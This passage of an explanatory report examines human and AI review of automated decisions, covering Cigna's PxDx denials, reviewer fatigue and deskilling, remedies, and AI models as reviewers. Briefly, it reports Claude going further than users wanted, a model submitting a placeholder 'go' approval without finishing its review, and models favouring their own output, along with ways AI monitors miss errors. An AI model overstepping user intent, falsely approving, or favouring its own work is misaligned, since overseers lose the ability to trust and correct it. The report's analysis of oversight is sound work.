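The best-documented example of reviewers who barely reviewed comes from the American health insurer Cigna and predates AI agents. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the process behind Cigna's 1.2-second denials, which the company called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. If a claim didn't match, a Cigna doctor signed the denial. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

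Internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022. That adds up to 100 hours of review, the time the invented insurer would spend on 1,000 claims. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Reviewing them at six minutes each would have taken more than six years of full-time work.

Cigna gave each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, which measured volume rather than accuracy. ProPublica also found a company document estimating that only 5% of patients would appeal. A low appeal rate would not show that the denials were correct, since most of the other patients may simply have paid the bill. One patient who persisted, himself a doctor, needed seven months and an outside reviewer to overturn the denial of a $350 blood test.

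The reporting doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Planted errors could have helped to answer that. They could have included, for example, claims whose codes didn't match but whose patient files justified the test. If the doctors never opened the files, as the former employees said, they could not have caught these errors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes for common, relatively cheap procedures and speeds up payment to doctors, and said that it was neither AI nor an algorithm. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* also quotes the company as saying that the review happens only after treatment, so nobody is refused care, and that most patients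 pay nothing extra when Cigna denies a claim.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and the case is still open. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had submitted evidence that their claims never went through it and the plaintiffs offered none to the contrary. According to Mondaq, the judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, but let stand the claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. The plans' terms required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary.

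Courthouse News points out that that ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether Cigna had done anything wrong. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had broken federal benefits law. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people. For an insurer, what matters most in the ruling is how much it depended on the plan's wording. A firm that promises customers a review by a qualified person may have to show that one took place, even where no statute requires it.

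### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

Tests with planted errors measure reviewers' current performance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, argue that the same reviewers will get worse. Oversight requires knowledge of the field, an understanding of what the system is doing, and critical judgment. People keep these abilities by using them, and an agent removes most occasions to do so. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more.

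Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make later approvals even worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the result. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training could reward smooth summaries that discourage checking.

The argument combines effects that operate over very different periods. The evidence for fatigue within a session is fairly good, including the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, but a night's sleep may well repair that fatigue. The paper presents no new data, and the evidence it cites for lasting loss of skill is weaker. It cites people's own reports of losing concentration and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connections between brain regions. Neither shows that experienced professionals become worse at spotting errors. The paper also cites research in which experienced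 programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. That shortcut is risky, but people can take it without having lost any skill.

Medicine offers better evidence, drawn from real regulated work and measuring an outcome that matters to patients. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

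Nobody appears to have shown the feedback loop through training in practice. Mitchell and colleagues call it potential, which is fair.

They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns pages to evaluate while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but the Claude Code data shows that users change how they supervise as they gain experience, although it is unknown whether they supervise better.

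Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they argue that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much, and that no screen design can offset the effects of a long shift. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people followed the biased system even though it displayed its reasons, which supports the point about explanations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine also found that people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. Their article also describes cases where oversight worked, including one in which child welfare experts corrected a faulty algorithm.

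The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably pursue their users' goals. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current rules require oversight anyway. An insurer would also still need oversight because an agent pursuing the right goals can misread a plumber's report.

Skill loss is therefore plausible enough to monitor but not yet established for people who review agents. An insurer could check for it with little extra work by giving each reviewer a few old claims every quarter, without the agent's proposals, and tracking the reviewer's accuracy over time. This would also give reviewers practice, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose.

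### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders from their computer system. For each extra reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Lower acceptance was linked particularly to repeated reminders, and the researchers found no evidence that workload in itself mattered. They measured whether clinicians accepted reminders, not whether they caught errors, and didn't assign the reminders at random. Still, the study suggests that an insurer should first remove requests that give reviewers no new information.

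Sending reviewers only suspicious cases should also reduce the rare-error problem. With the predictor from the insurer example in the escalation gate, 14% of the claims they read would be wrong instead of 2%.

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of showing AI advice to 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made people think first, for example by having them commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced their acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. People still accepted some wrong advice, and they liked the most effective designs least. The study was a proper experiment, but it used volunteers and a task with no real consequences.

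Judging first also takes longer. If it lengthens a review from six minutes to ten, raising its cost from €6 to €10, and lifts the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the extra €4 is worth spending only when an error would cost more than €1,000. The insurer could require it only for large claims and refusals.

**Time limits and rotation.** It is unclear whether shorter shifts help reviewers catch more errors. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening that covered almost 1.2 million women. Two readers check each batch of mammograms, and in half the batches the second reader worked in reverse order. If attention faded towards the end of a batch, the two readers would be tired on different images and should together miss fewer cancers. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% without it, and detection did not fall as they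 worked through a batch.

Unlike these radiologists, Anthropic's testers got worse after 50 requests. Training, the stakes or the length of the batches could explain the difference, but the two studies don't show which. An insurer can find out which group its reviewers resemble by recording how far into the shift each planted error appeared. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks, but they report no trial results for either. They rightly point out that a scheduled break doesn't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired.

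**Better evidence displays.** The studies above indicate that giving reviewers more explanation does not reliably help. Removing the agent's own account may help more. Anthropic found that its automatic check worked better when it received only the user's messages and the agent's actions, without the agent's comments or the results its tools returned. The reviewer there was a model, so this is only weak evidence about people.

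An insurer can run its own trial of a new screen by randomly assigning reviewers' cases to the old or new version and planting errors in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, it needs about 150 planted errors per version, or €1,800 of reviewers' time, which is what it spends on one day of review.

### AI as the first or only reviewer

The 89% that Anthropic's check achieved raises the question of whether software should do the reviewing, but the figure depends on the test. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic said at the time that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in its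 August announcement it still recommended that people review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) tested AI models on a task closer to office work. A program generated 300 fictional company projects, such as buying software, and each went through five or six reviews in areas such as law, security and procurement. To succeed, a model had to reach the right decision, list the right problems and actions, quote its evidence exactly and stay within its authority.

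| Reviewer | Reviews fully correct | Projects with every review correct | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 77% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 42% | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74% | 25% | 1 |
| Ordinary software with fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The models' decisions were better than the table suggests. Gemini reached the right decision every time, and all its failures came from how it quoted evidence. Those failures still matter to an auditor, but DeepSeek's approval of a bad project is more worrying. The model ran out of room to finish its review and submitted a placeholder answer, which happened to be "go", so a gate that accepted it would approve a project without a finished review.

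The models were also inconsistent. When each model reviewed 15 projects three more times, Gemini was right all three times on nine projects, Luna on three and DeepSeek on none.

Canale gave all the reviewers explicit rules and a structured list of facts, and with these, ordinary code was perfect (last row of the table). An insurer that has both should write the rules in code and use the model only for reading messy documents, a task this benchmark did not test. The benchmark also did not include human reviewers, so it can't show whether the models did better or worse than people.

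Canale also warns against counting cases instead of hours. If the 20% of cases that still need a person used to take twice as long as the average case, they made up 40% of the original hours. If they now take 50% longer because the specialist has to reconstruct what the software did, they take up 60% of the original hours.

An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent, especially if both run on the same model, and it may also favour work that resembles its own. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch used its own research tasks, not insurance claims, but the finding is a good reason not to let a model be the only judge of a proposal it might have written. Using a different company's model should help, though two models can still make the same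 mistake. The insurer can measure how often this happens by giving the same test claims, with planted errors, to the agent, the AI reviewer and the staff.

People and software can also miss the same cases. The human testers stopped six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that Anthropic's check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding the testers to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

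This affects the order of review. Suppose an AI reviewer stopped 89% of the insurer's 20 wrong claims a day, leaving about two among the 980 claims it passed. If people then had to approve all 980, they would be looking for one error in every 450 claims or so. Even if they caught 60% of the errors, a review would be worth its cost only where an error loses about €4,500 or more. It makes more sense for people to decide the cases that the AI reviewer stops, check a random sample of the ones it passes, and keep reading every claim where the stakes are high or the law requires it.

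Canale notes that an organisation remains accountable for reviews it delegates to an agent. A second model cannot replace the human involvement that data protection law may require before a significant refusal, or the clinician that California requires for a denial of care. Where an AI reviewer works alone, the insurer should name a manager who answers for its results, sees what share of errors it catches, and can switch it off.
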